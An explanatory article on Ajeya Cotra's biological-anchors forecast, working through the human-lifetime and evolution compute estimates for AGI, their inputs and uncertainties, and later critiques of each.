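# Human-lifetime and evolution compute anchors as estimates for AGI that learns from experience

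## What the two anchors measure and why learning from experience divides them

The lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor are two estimates of how much computation it might take to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 1e24 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). The evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans, about 1e41 operations. To estimate roughly when AGI might become feasible, forecasters compare these totals with the computing power AI developers can afford.

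The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP per second. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to train a model. Training means adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour) until it performs well. The totals are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

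Both anchors start from the fact that a physical process produced human brains, which have general intelligence. If computers can reproduce what matters in that process, some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. In a 2022 summary, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the brain's role in this argument as a "proof of concept". The argument doesn't establish how much computation a developer would need with a learning method worse than the brain's. It also doesn't settle whether "training" a brain means a child growing up or hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

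### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the idea into a full forecasting method. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. This means it would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25.

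That is a different target from AGI, which matters when comparing forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the disagreement over dates to differing definitions. Cotra's target is fairly close to AGI, though, because she thought a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

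She considered six answers to the question of how much compute "trained" the human brain, and gave each a probability. From cheapest to most expensive they are:

| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to about age 32 | ~1e28 (~1e27 before a correction) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, feedback within seconds or minutes | ~1e31 | 20% |
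| Genome | Brain-like processing power, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | ~3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like processing power, feedback within hours or days | ~3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like processing power, feedback within months or years | ~1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | ~1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | None | None | 10% |

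The weights are Cotra's judgments, and she said they would differ from person to person. Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different weights, with 15% on short horizons and 20% on long ones.

Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 1e28 FLOP, well above the raw 1e24, because she made two adjustments. She first raised the estimate by about three orders of magnitude, because existing models already needed far more data than a person meets in a lifetime and human artefacts usually cost more to make than their natural counterparts. The second adjustment was economic. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, more than any other system of 2019, at a cost of roughly $1 million. Cotra argued that if so little compute could produce transformative AI, some well-funded company would have done it already. She therefore ruled out everything below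 1e23 and lowered the probability of values from there to 1e27, which removed about 30% of the anchor's probability.

Cotra's correction applies only to the algorithms of 2020. Companies could buy more compute then, but they could not use a learning method that nobody had discovered. Someone who thinks AGI requires such a method can accept the correction and still hold that a lifetime's compute will one day be enough.

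The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) called Cotra's Bio Anchors report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s but judged that its headline date, in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the report, cites a finding that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. That error affects the estimate of how soon developers will reach an anchor, but not the amount of compute each biological anchor specifies.

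### Effective horizon length

Four of the six anchors lie between the two extremes, and what spreads them out is mostly a single quantity. Effective horizon length is how much experience must pass before one can tell whether a change to the model helped. Someone balancing a pole on one hand learns within a second whether a movement was a mistake. Someone running a company may wait years. Cotra measured the quantity in subjective seconds, a subjective second being the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second (for a language model, three or four words of text). Her formula is

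$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where *F* is the model's FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length and *P* is the number of parameters. The last term, with constants *K* and *α* that she estimated from existing models, gives the number of horizons' worth of experience that training requires. Horizon length multiplies everything else, so a task with feedback after an hour costs 3,600 times as much to learn as one with feedback after a second, other things equal.

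Cotra worked through the cost of training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. With *K* at 1,700 and *α* at 0.8, the model needs some 65 billion hour-long tries, and the total comes to about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. (Her printed working has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs, but 3e9 is the value that gives her answer.)

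For a transformative model, she assumed about 3e14 parameters and 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short horizons range from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, her medium horizons from there to about a week and a half, and her long horizons from there to 32 subjective years.

If evolution shaped the human ability to learn quickly, it did so by comparing animals over whole generations. Training a model to have the same ability might therefore require a long horizon, with feedback on a similar timescale. But Cotra listed several ways to shorten the feedback loop. A model can imitate human experts, or learn from a supervisor who knows which immediate actions lead to good results later. It can also master short steps of reasoning and chain them together, and some skills learned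 on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

The compute estimate depends heavily on how far such transfer goes. In one of her toy models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Nobody has measured this share, but raising it from 20% to 80% reduces the average horizon from about 4.4 subjective years to 15 minutes, and the compute by five orders of magnitude.

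Later work has not settled the question of horizon length. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a lay account of the method, reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that reviewers found horizon length, which he calls "task type", the most contentious part of the analysis. He thinks Cotra tended to overestimate the compute needed. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research done at Epoch, tentatively concludes that horizon length cannot support numerical forecasts, because it is too hard to measure and because training on easier or related tasks saves too much compute. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) expected transformative AI sooner than before, partly because training on short horizons might be enough.

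The genome anchor keeps the long horizon, of one to 32 subjective years, and reduces the number of parameters instead. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution searched among genomes, a far smaller space than that of all possible brains. Researchers who could search a similarly small space would save many orders of magnitude of compute. Cotra doubted that they could, because no existing architecture performs so much computation with so few parameters. She also noted that if the anchor were right, a model that learned new video games like a person should have cost under $3 million to train, but nobody had one in 2020.

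### The dispute over human data and experience

Researchers disagree about where a general intelligence would get most of what it knows. Some expect it to come mainly from human data through pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict a very large body of text or other material, mostly made by people, before any further training. Several researchers told Cotra that prediction builds up useful concepts, that these transfer to a wide range of skills, and that a little extra training on each skill then brings the model to human level. The main evidence for this view is the breadth of present language models.

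The other side expects general intelligence from agents that learn by acting and observing what follows. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of this position. David Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level", but they think developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. New theorems and technologies are also, by definition, absent from that data. And if people grade a model's answers before seeing the consequences, the model cannot discover strategies that its graders fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that keep learning over years, with rewards from the environment, such as exam results or the measured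 strength of a material.

Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to learn from its own attempts. But a proof checker gives clear, immediate feedback, which few activities outside mathematics, programming and games offer. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never progressed from simulated problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world, but they predict that the next generation will.

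AlphaProof also shows that the two sides overlap, since it began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the overlap in a footnote, where they say that a dog learns entirely from experience but that people are part of that experience. Silver's company, however, now uses "no pre-training, no human data", according to its investor Sequoia Capital in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Large laboratories combine the two methods, and the balance between them may be shifting. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that OpenAI did not build GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model, and takes this as some evidence that the company saw more to gain from reinforcement learning.

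### Inner learning and outer search

A newborn animal is already a very good learner. This complicates using the lifetime anchor for an agent that learns from its own experience, even though such an agent looks like a young animal. As AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* puts it, people get their "training" both from their own lives and from the evolutionary history recorded in their genome.

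There are thus two processes to account for. Inner learning takes place within one life, or one training run. Outer search is the process that produced the learner's learning rule, drives and starting structure. For humans, the outer search was natural selection. Cotra thinks it shaped the brain's architecture, its mechanisms of motivation and attention, its development in childhood and the rules by which its connections change. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, physical objects and how languages work.

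The lifetime anchor includes only inner learning and takes the learner as given. It is the right figure for a developer who already has something as good as a newborn's brain or can write it down. The evolution anchor also includes the outer search. It sums the activity of every nervous system that ever lived, so it covers all the lifetimes of learning through which selection worked. It is the right figure for a developer who must start from almost nothing and can search no better than nature did.

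Which case applies to present-day AI depends on whether researchers can design a good learner by hand. Cotra thought this unlikely. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes the same kind of small correction after every example, and she saw little sign in decades of use that it was approaching human sample efficiency (how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill). She expected developers to turn to meta-learning, in which gradient descent searches for a model that has its own, better way of learning. In one version she sketched, this outer search would put a population of agents into rich simulated worlds, where they would compete, cooperate and learn from experience throughout episodes lasting several subjective years.

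Even so, an outer search need not use as much computation as evolution did. Cotra pointed out that animal populations were far larger than an efficient search would require, and that survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She also observed that AlphaStar used less computation than one second of evolutionary history, so the evolution anchor implies it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Karnofsky calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" for similar reasons. The long-horizon and genome anchors are attempts to estimate the computation a more efficient outer search would need. The long-horizon anchor keeps evolution's slow feedback but searches with gradient descent, and the genome anchor also shrinks the space to be searched.

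Human data complicate the comparison, because a pretrained model begins with the results of many other people's learning. An agent without pretraining has no such start, so the choice between the anchors depends on what its designers built in. Two people can agree that future AI agents will learn from experience and still disagree by a factor of 1e17 (1e41 versus 1e24) about the compute required, if one believes that we nearly have the right learner and the other that it has yet to be found. A computer that performed a human lifetime's worth of computation every second would need about three billion years to match the evolution anchor. Cotra's medians differ by 13 orders of magnitude, because she raised the lifetime figure and left the evolution figure unchanged. A range that wide makes the method better suited to setting limits than to picking a year, as Karnofsky argues in *“Biological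 anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

To narrow the range, one first computes the two biological totals, with their uncertainties. One then measures how efficiently present systems learn, which indicates how far they are from the learner assumed in the lifetime anchor, and accounts for whatever pretraining on human data can replace. Choosing an anchor for a given view of how AGI will learn makes sense only after these steps. One can then check the resulting figure against existing hardware and the real time that experience takes, and finally estimate dates.

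## Estimating the compute of one human lifetime

The lifetime estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$C = B \times T \times I$$

*B* is the brain's processing rate in FLOP/s, *T* is the number of seconds a person spends learning, and *I* is the inefficiency factor, which is how many times more compute an artificial learner needs than the brain to reach the same result. Multiplying *B* by *T* gives the raw biological total, about 1e24 FLOP. Multiplying that total by *I*, the least certain of the three, gives an estimate for a machine.

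### The brain's processing rate

A brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can count its FLOP directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. Cotra, a colleague of his at Open Philanthropy, drew on his analysis for her forecast.

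The method Carlsmith trusts most is to count the signals between brain cells and estimate the FLOP needed to model each one. Brain cells called neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. The human brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, 1e13 to 1e15 spikes cross synapses every second. In the simplest model, each crossing changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes a computer one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per crossing to cover complications such as how a spike's effect builds and fades over several milliseconds. Multiplying crossings per second by FLOP per crossing gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

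The result depends on the firing rate, and many earlier estimates used roughly 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith chose a much lower rate because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. He relied on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. Simple models of firing need about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and the much more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model needs about a million. Across 1e11 neurons, that comes to roughly 1e15 and 1e17 FLOP/s, both within the same range. Carlsmith thought that learning, mostly changes in the strength of synapses, probably fits too, though he was less sure. He doubted that the brain's other forms of signalling would add much. Glial cells, for example, are about as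 numerous as neurons, so even if each needed as much compute as a neuron, they would at most double the total.

Simulating a brain in detail would take far more compute than matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, ranging from 1e18 FLOP/s for a simulated network of spiking neurons to 1e25 FLOP/s for a simulation that includes the brain's metabolism. Those figures are relevant to a lifetime estimate only if intelligence depends on that level of detail.

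Carlsmith's second method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and scales up. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) applies it to an image classifier that needs 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that a classifier as good as human vision would need 100 times more, or 1e12 FLOP/s, and that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex is 1% to 10% of the brain by neuron count, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. He described both guesses as "very made-up", and other plausible choices yield anything from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Similar calculations from the retina give 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s, depending on how much he assumed the retina does.

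The third method uses physics to set a rough ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most 7e21 bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so this computer could perform at most about 1e21 FLOP a second. This isn't a strict limit on the brain, because a computation can in theory avoid nearly all erasure. Carlsmith still thought the brain was unlikely to require more than 1e21 FLOP a second. He was partly deferring to experts who were confident of this, and his other methods generally gave lower estimates. He also found some arguments about the brain's hardware plausible, including one based on the fact that a single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times more energy than erasing one bit.

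The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 and performs 1e14 FLOP/s. If the brain's computing power is proportional to its ability to move information, 1e14 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. AI Impacts used the ratio of communication to computation in supercomputers to calculate a range of 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate closely and put little weight on them.

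Overall, he judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the true requirement exceeds 1e21 FLOP/s. Even if 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, a better design might need far less.

Two considerations could raise the central value. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, it would make 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second, and each update might take several FLOP. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. The network they needed was so large that the same approach would take about 1e21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith gave this result little weight, partly because Beniaguev and colleagues were trying to predict individual spikes very precisely and a smaller network might have been adequate.

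Other considerations could lower the estimate. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so it might be enough to model groups of neurons rather than each one. Carlsmith also noted that counting transistor activity greatly overestimates an ordinary computer's FLOP/s, and counting spikes may likewise overestimate the brain's. He found the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one.

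These estimates don't rest on a good understanding of how brains compute. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, whose workings engineers fully understand, and couldn't recover how it processes information. A value of 1e15, give or take two orders of magnitude, is therefore a reasonable guess, and a future result could easily fall outside that range.

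### The duration of learning

Duration is much easier. Cotra took 1e9 seconds, about 32 years, as the time an intelligent person needs to go from infancy to peak productivity. The raw total is then

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Stopping at age 16 would halve this total, and continuing to age 63 would double it. Running the learner faster than real time doesn't change the total, because the machine performs the same operations in fewer hours.

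A larger ambiguity is how much one learner has to know. A 32-year-old has usually mastered one profession, while AGI can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. If a single model had to learn 100 professions one after another, at ten years each, that would add 1,000 years, or about 3e10 seconds, and make the total about 30 times larger. The standard estimate leaves out this extra time because it is for a system that can learn whichever job it is given, as a capable adult can. An estimate for a system that has all the expertise by the end of training needs a larger *T*.

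### Cotra's inefficiency factor

Cotra's raw estimate for one human lifetime is 1e24 FLOP. She didn't think a machine could match a person with that much compute, so she multiplied the estimate by about 1,000, which moved the median to 1e27. In its summary, Epoch AI gets 1e27 by "plugging in the numbers about brain FLOP/s", which makes 1e27 look like the raw figure, although in Cotra's report it already includes the factor of 1,000.

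Her most direct evidence was the amount of data that neural networks need even to fall far short of general intelligence. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a human about 1e11 seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played for the equivalent of 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar for 10,000.

She also drew on a brief investigation by Christiano, which had found that human artefacts typically use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run than their natural counterparts and are 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on manufacturing cost. Cotra thought lifetime compute was more like a manufacturing cost, since it is needed to produce an adult mind, so she applied a larger penalty to it than she had to the brain's compute per second.

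Another reason was her assumption, in the neural network anchors, that a transformative model would use ten times more FLOP per subjective second than the brain. A larger model uses more compute on each piece of training data and also needs more data, so a tenfold increase in size raises training compute about a hundredfold. Finally, she made some allowance for what babies inherit.

Cotra called her choice of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and put a distribution around it with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail of higher values.

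The thousandfold factor could represent, for example, a model that uses ten times the brain's compute per second and needs 100 lifetimes of experience. That is still little experience for a model of that size. With the formula and constants from her neural network anchors, a transformative model with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 subjective seconds of training, or 650,000 lifetimes, even if feedback arrives every second. So even with the thousandfold increase, the lifetime anchor assumes that AI developers will greatly improve on present methods.

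Cotra saw two ways that could happen. A much smaller model might be enough, with 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and feedback every one to ten seconds. The same formula then gives between 1e23 and 7e25 FLOP. She thought this unlikely, because it implies an architecture far more efficient than the one natural selection produced. Or researchers might train a brain-sized model that needs vastly less data than the trend predicts. She knew of no plausible way to do that either, but this possibility matters most for AI that learns from experience, because advocates of that approach are looking for a better learner.

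### The update against low values

Cotra's last step, the economic correction, raised her median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. Its penalty on values above AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP shrank steadily with each order of magnitude and reached zero at 1e27.

The cut raises the median because all the probability it removed lay below the old median of 1e27. It removed about 30 percentage points, leaving 20 below 1e27 and 50 above. The new median has 35 points on each side, so it sits at the old 65th percentile, about 1e28.

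Cotra also argued that the raw lifetime figure implies implausibly sudden AI progress. If a transformative model had been within reach in 2020, annual economic growth could have jumped directly from about 3% to about 30%, and investors would have been greatly undervaluing AI companies.

Later models added evidence that the raw lifetime figure was too low for the methods then in use. Epoch AI estimates that by 2022 Google had trained its language model PaLM on about 2.5e24 FLOP, and PaLM wasn't AGI. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, PaLM's training compute was about 2.5 times the raw lifetime total, so the inefficiency factor for its training method must be above 2.5.

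### Whether the factor counts inefficiency twice

There is a good case that part of Cotra's factor counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 1e15 is the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's work, so it already includes any extra computation needed to do that work on a computer. Suppose a chip performs 5e9 FLOP per joule. Running a brain's worth of computation on such chips takes 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. That figure already includes the machine's disadvantage, so it would be wrong to multiply it by another 1,000 because machines tend to use more energy than organs. Multiplying FLOP by a penalty taken from comparisons between machines and organs looks like the same mistake.

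This objection is strong against the comparisons with natural counterparts, but it doesn't apply to the evidence about data. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed each second to match a brain that has already learned. His estimate doesn't cover how much experience a computer needs to get there, so it doesn't account for GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of data. The right value of *I* therefore depends mostly on the learning method. If future systems learn the way GPT-3 and AlphaStar did, a factor of 100 or more is reasonable. If researchers discover an algorithm that learns as much from each hour as a person does, the factor should be close to 1.

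It could even be less than 1. A computer that multiplied two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would do far more work than one that multiplied them directly. Similarly, if researchers understood the brain's learning algorithm, they could program it directly and leave out whatever the brain does only because it is made of cells. The brain also had to fit inside a skull and grow from a single cell, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. These are among the reasons Carlsmith gave for thinking that fewer FLOP/s might be enough.

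For the same reason, though, this saving can also be counted twice. Carlsmith's estimate already assumes much less compute than a detailed simulation would need, since it allows between one and 100 FLOP for each spike crossing a synapse. Someone who chooses 1e13 for the brain because most biological detail is unnecessary, and then sets *I* at 0.1 for that same reason, has counted the saving twice. Christiano also expected that the brain, using most of its resources, performs at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible, which would limit the savings on those tasks. The first working version of a new algorithm would probably be inefficient, so a factor well below 1 is more plausible after some years of engineering than at discovery. If *I* is 1 or less, the hardware for AGI may already be plentiful.

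### Whether the comparisons tell us anything about 2020

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different objection in a 2026 comment on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as the energy efficiency of the V100 chip. (For the lifetime anchor, which rests partly on similar comparisons, she used a slightly higher figure of three orders of magnitude.) Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these reference points have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone making the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same number.

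That is awkward because Cotra's forecast is about the algorithms of 2020, and she expected later ones to need less compute. According to Epoch AI, she expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit. Twenty years at that pace is about eight doublings, or a factor of 256, which would remove nearly all of the 2.5 orders of magnitude by 2040. But a forecaster who used kidneys and leaves as evidence that year would add them back.

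Cotra's best defence is that she also relied on how much data GPT-3 (2020) and AlphaStar (2019) needed to learn. That evidence reflects the methods of the time, and a forecaster in 2040 will have other systems to measure. A forecaster could reasonably drop the comparisons with organs and set the factor from measured learning efficiency alone, updating it as systems improve.

### Low, central and high cases

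The table combines the three inputs. The brain figures are the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's preferred range. The low inefficiency factor is for an efficient program based on a brain-like algorithm, the central one is Cotra's median, and the high one is the top of Christiano's range for manufacturing.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Spread (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain rate (FLOP/s) | 1e13 | 1e15 | 1e17 | 4 |
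| Learning time (seconds) | 5e8 (16 years) | 1e9 (32 years) | 2e9 (63 years) | 0.6 |
| Raw lifetime total (FLOP) | 5e21 | 1e24 | 2e26 | 4.6 |
| Inefficiency factor | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 6 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5e20 | 1e27 | 2e31 | 10.6 |

The inefficiency factor contributes the most uncertainty. With the other inputs at their central values, varying it moves the estimate from 1e23 to 1e29 FLOP. Varying only the brain rate moves it from 1e25 to 1e29, and varying only the learning time moves it from 5e26 to 2e27. A better measure of how efficiently machines learn would therefore narrow the estimate more than better neuroscience would.

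The full range of 10.6 orders of magnitude exaggerates the uncertainty because it sets all three inputs to their extremes at once. If the inputs were independent, their spreads would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 7.2 orders of magnitude. They probably aren't independent, because a high brain rate may mean that the estimate includes a lot of biological detail that a well-written program could skip. In that case, a high rate goes with a low factor, and the range narrows further.

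The low case is well under the 1e23 FLOP used for AlphaStar, so Cotra rules it out for 2020 algorithms in her update. An algorithm discovered later could still need that little compute. The high case is close to the median of her short-horizon neural network anchor, about 1e31 FLOP.

### The inherited starting point

The raw total leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the newborn's brain. Cotra included an allowance for this in her factor of 1,000, but she assumed that developers could supply an equivalent starting point fairly easily, with some trial and error or some extra learning at the start of training.

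Trial and error takes a lot of compute when each trial is a simulated lifetime. Suppose developers have a thousand candidate designs and must train each for a full lifetime to find out which one becomes a capable adult. The search would take 1,000 times 1e24, or 1e27 FLOP, even if the successful design learns exactly as efficiently as a person. That equals Cotra's median before the update. Developers could use much less compute by abandoning poor designs early or testing small versions, but a harder search could also take millions of trials. The evolution anchor is equivalent to 1e17 trials at 1e24 FLOP each.

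## Estimating the compute of evolution

Like the lifetime estimate, the evolution anchor is a product of three numbers:

$$C = t \times n \times f$$

Here *t* is the number of seconds since the first neurons, *n* is the number of animals alive at a typical moment, and *f* is the FLOP/s that a typical animal's nervous system performs. With Cotra's values, this comes to

$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s per animal} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

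(*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, but the median in Cotra's own report is 1e41.)

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex organisms, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16. She used nematodes, a group of small worms, to estimate the population and the compute per animal. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive today. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm, or roughly one FLOP/s per synapse, in line with her figure for the human brain.

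Cotra concluded that the average human ancestor over the whole period was tiny, and she used nematodes to stand in for it. A large brain does vastly more computation than a worm's, and today's seven billion humans together perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes' 1e25. But people were much rarer for most of their history, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra hadn't looked into these inputs very thoroughly and thought that more research could easily improve them.

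### How much each input matters

Because the formula is a product, a tenfold change in any input changes the total tenfold. The time is fairly certain, but the population could be ten times higher or lower. The computation per animal is the least certain, because it depends on how much detail a simulation of a neuron needs. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with an extremely simple model and 1.2 million with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Simulating a nematode's 302 neurons would then take about 3e5 or 4e8 FLOP/s, both well above Cotra's 1e4.

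| Change to one input | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1e41 |
| First neurons a billion years ago | 3e41 |
| 1e20 animals alive at a time | 1e40 |
| 1e22 animals alive at a time | 1e42 |
| Simple model of each neuron | 3e42 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model of each neuron | 4e45 |

Shulman and Bostrom also made an estimate, eight years before Cotra's, by counting neurons. They assumed 1e19 insects with 1e5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 1e25 neurons. They assumed that simulating a neuron takes from about 1 FLOP/s, for a model that treats groups of neurons together, to about 1e10 FLOP/s, for a very detailed one. They calculated that a computer would need between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year. A year has about 3e7 seconds, so the total would be 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP.

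The low end of that range looks like a mistake. At 1 FLOP/s each, 1e25 neurons running for a billion years perform 3e41 FLOP, a thousand times more than 3e38. The corrected range begins just above Cotra's figure. But much of the apparent disagreement comes from the compute assumed per neuron. Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s for 302 neurons is 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 1e25 neurons would perform 3e42 FLOP over 1e16 seconds, only 30 times her total. Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count is also deliberately high, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. So 1e41 FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the computation neurons performed, if a simple model of a neuron is good enough.

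### Criticisms of the estimate

It is harder to say whether neural activity is the right thing to count. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms and tried to quantify each in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review they wrote for a mentorship programme.

| Criticism | Change | New total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate omits the environment | Adds 5e27 to 4e29 or more | 1e41 |
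| A faithful copy must include every molecule | Replaces the estimate | 1e60 |
| Earth's energy supply is a better basis | Replaces the estimate | 1e45 |
| Evolution may have been lucky on Earth | Up by as much as six orders of magnitude | 1e41 to 1e47 |
| The estimate omits the search over brain designs | Up, by an unknown amount | None given |
| Evolutionary algorithms are inefficient | Down, by an unknown amount | None given |
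| AI progress depends on new methods | Unclear | None given |

Jennifer Lin made the criticism about brain designs, arguing that evolution searched a much larger set of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover. Brains, for instance, have complicated feedback loops, and their structure changes during an animal's life. She suggested estimating the size of that set and then how much compute it would take to search it, but nobody knows how to specify the set. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the point about new methods and concluded that forecasters should discard biological anchors altogether. His objection applies equally to all six anchors, so it doesn't help in choosing a number for the evolution anchor.

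### The cost of an environment

A developer who re-runs evolution on a computer has to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains, just as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo needed a simulated board to play on. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had left out the compute for simulating the environment. He wasn't sure how large it was but thought it could be many orders of magnitude, which made the anchor less convincing to him as an upper limit.

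Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify the objection with two existing simulations. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft performs about 5e11 FLOP/s, and running it for as long as animals have had neurons takes 5e27 FLOP. A supercomputer that modelled the Earth's atmosphere peaked at 4e13 FLOP/s, or 4e29 FLOP over the same period. Both totals are at most a few trillionths of 1e41 FLOP. But one copy of Minecraft provides a world for a handful of players, and an evolving population of 1e21 animals needs much more.

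A commenter on Sempere's post asked how detailed a simulated world could be if it took less compute than the neurons. If the environment gets 4e24 FLOP/s, compared with 1e25 for the animals, each of the Earth's 5e14 square metres gets about 1e10 FLOP/s, and each plot of ten metres by ten gets about 1e12. The commenter compared that with a high-end graphics card and thought it was probably enough for a very detailed simulation. Divided among the animals, however, the same compute gives each worm only about 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP/s would raise the total to 1e48 FLOP.

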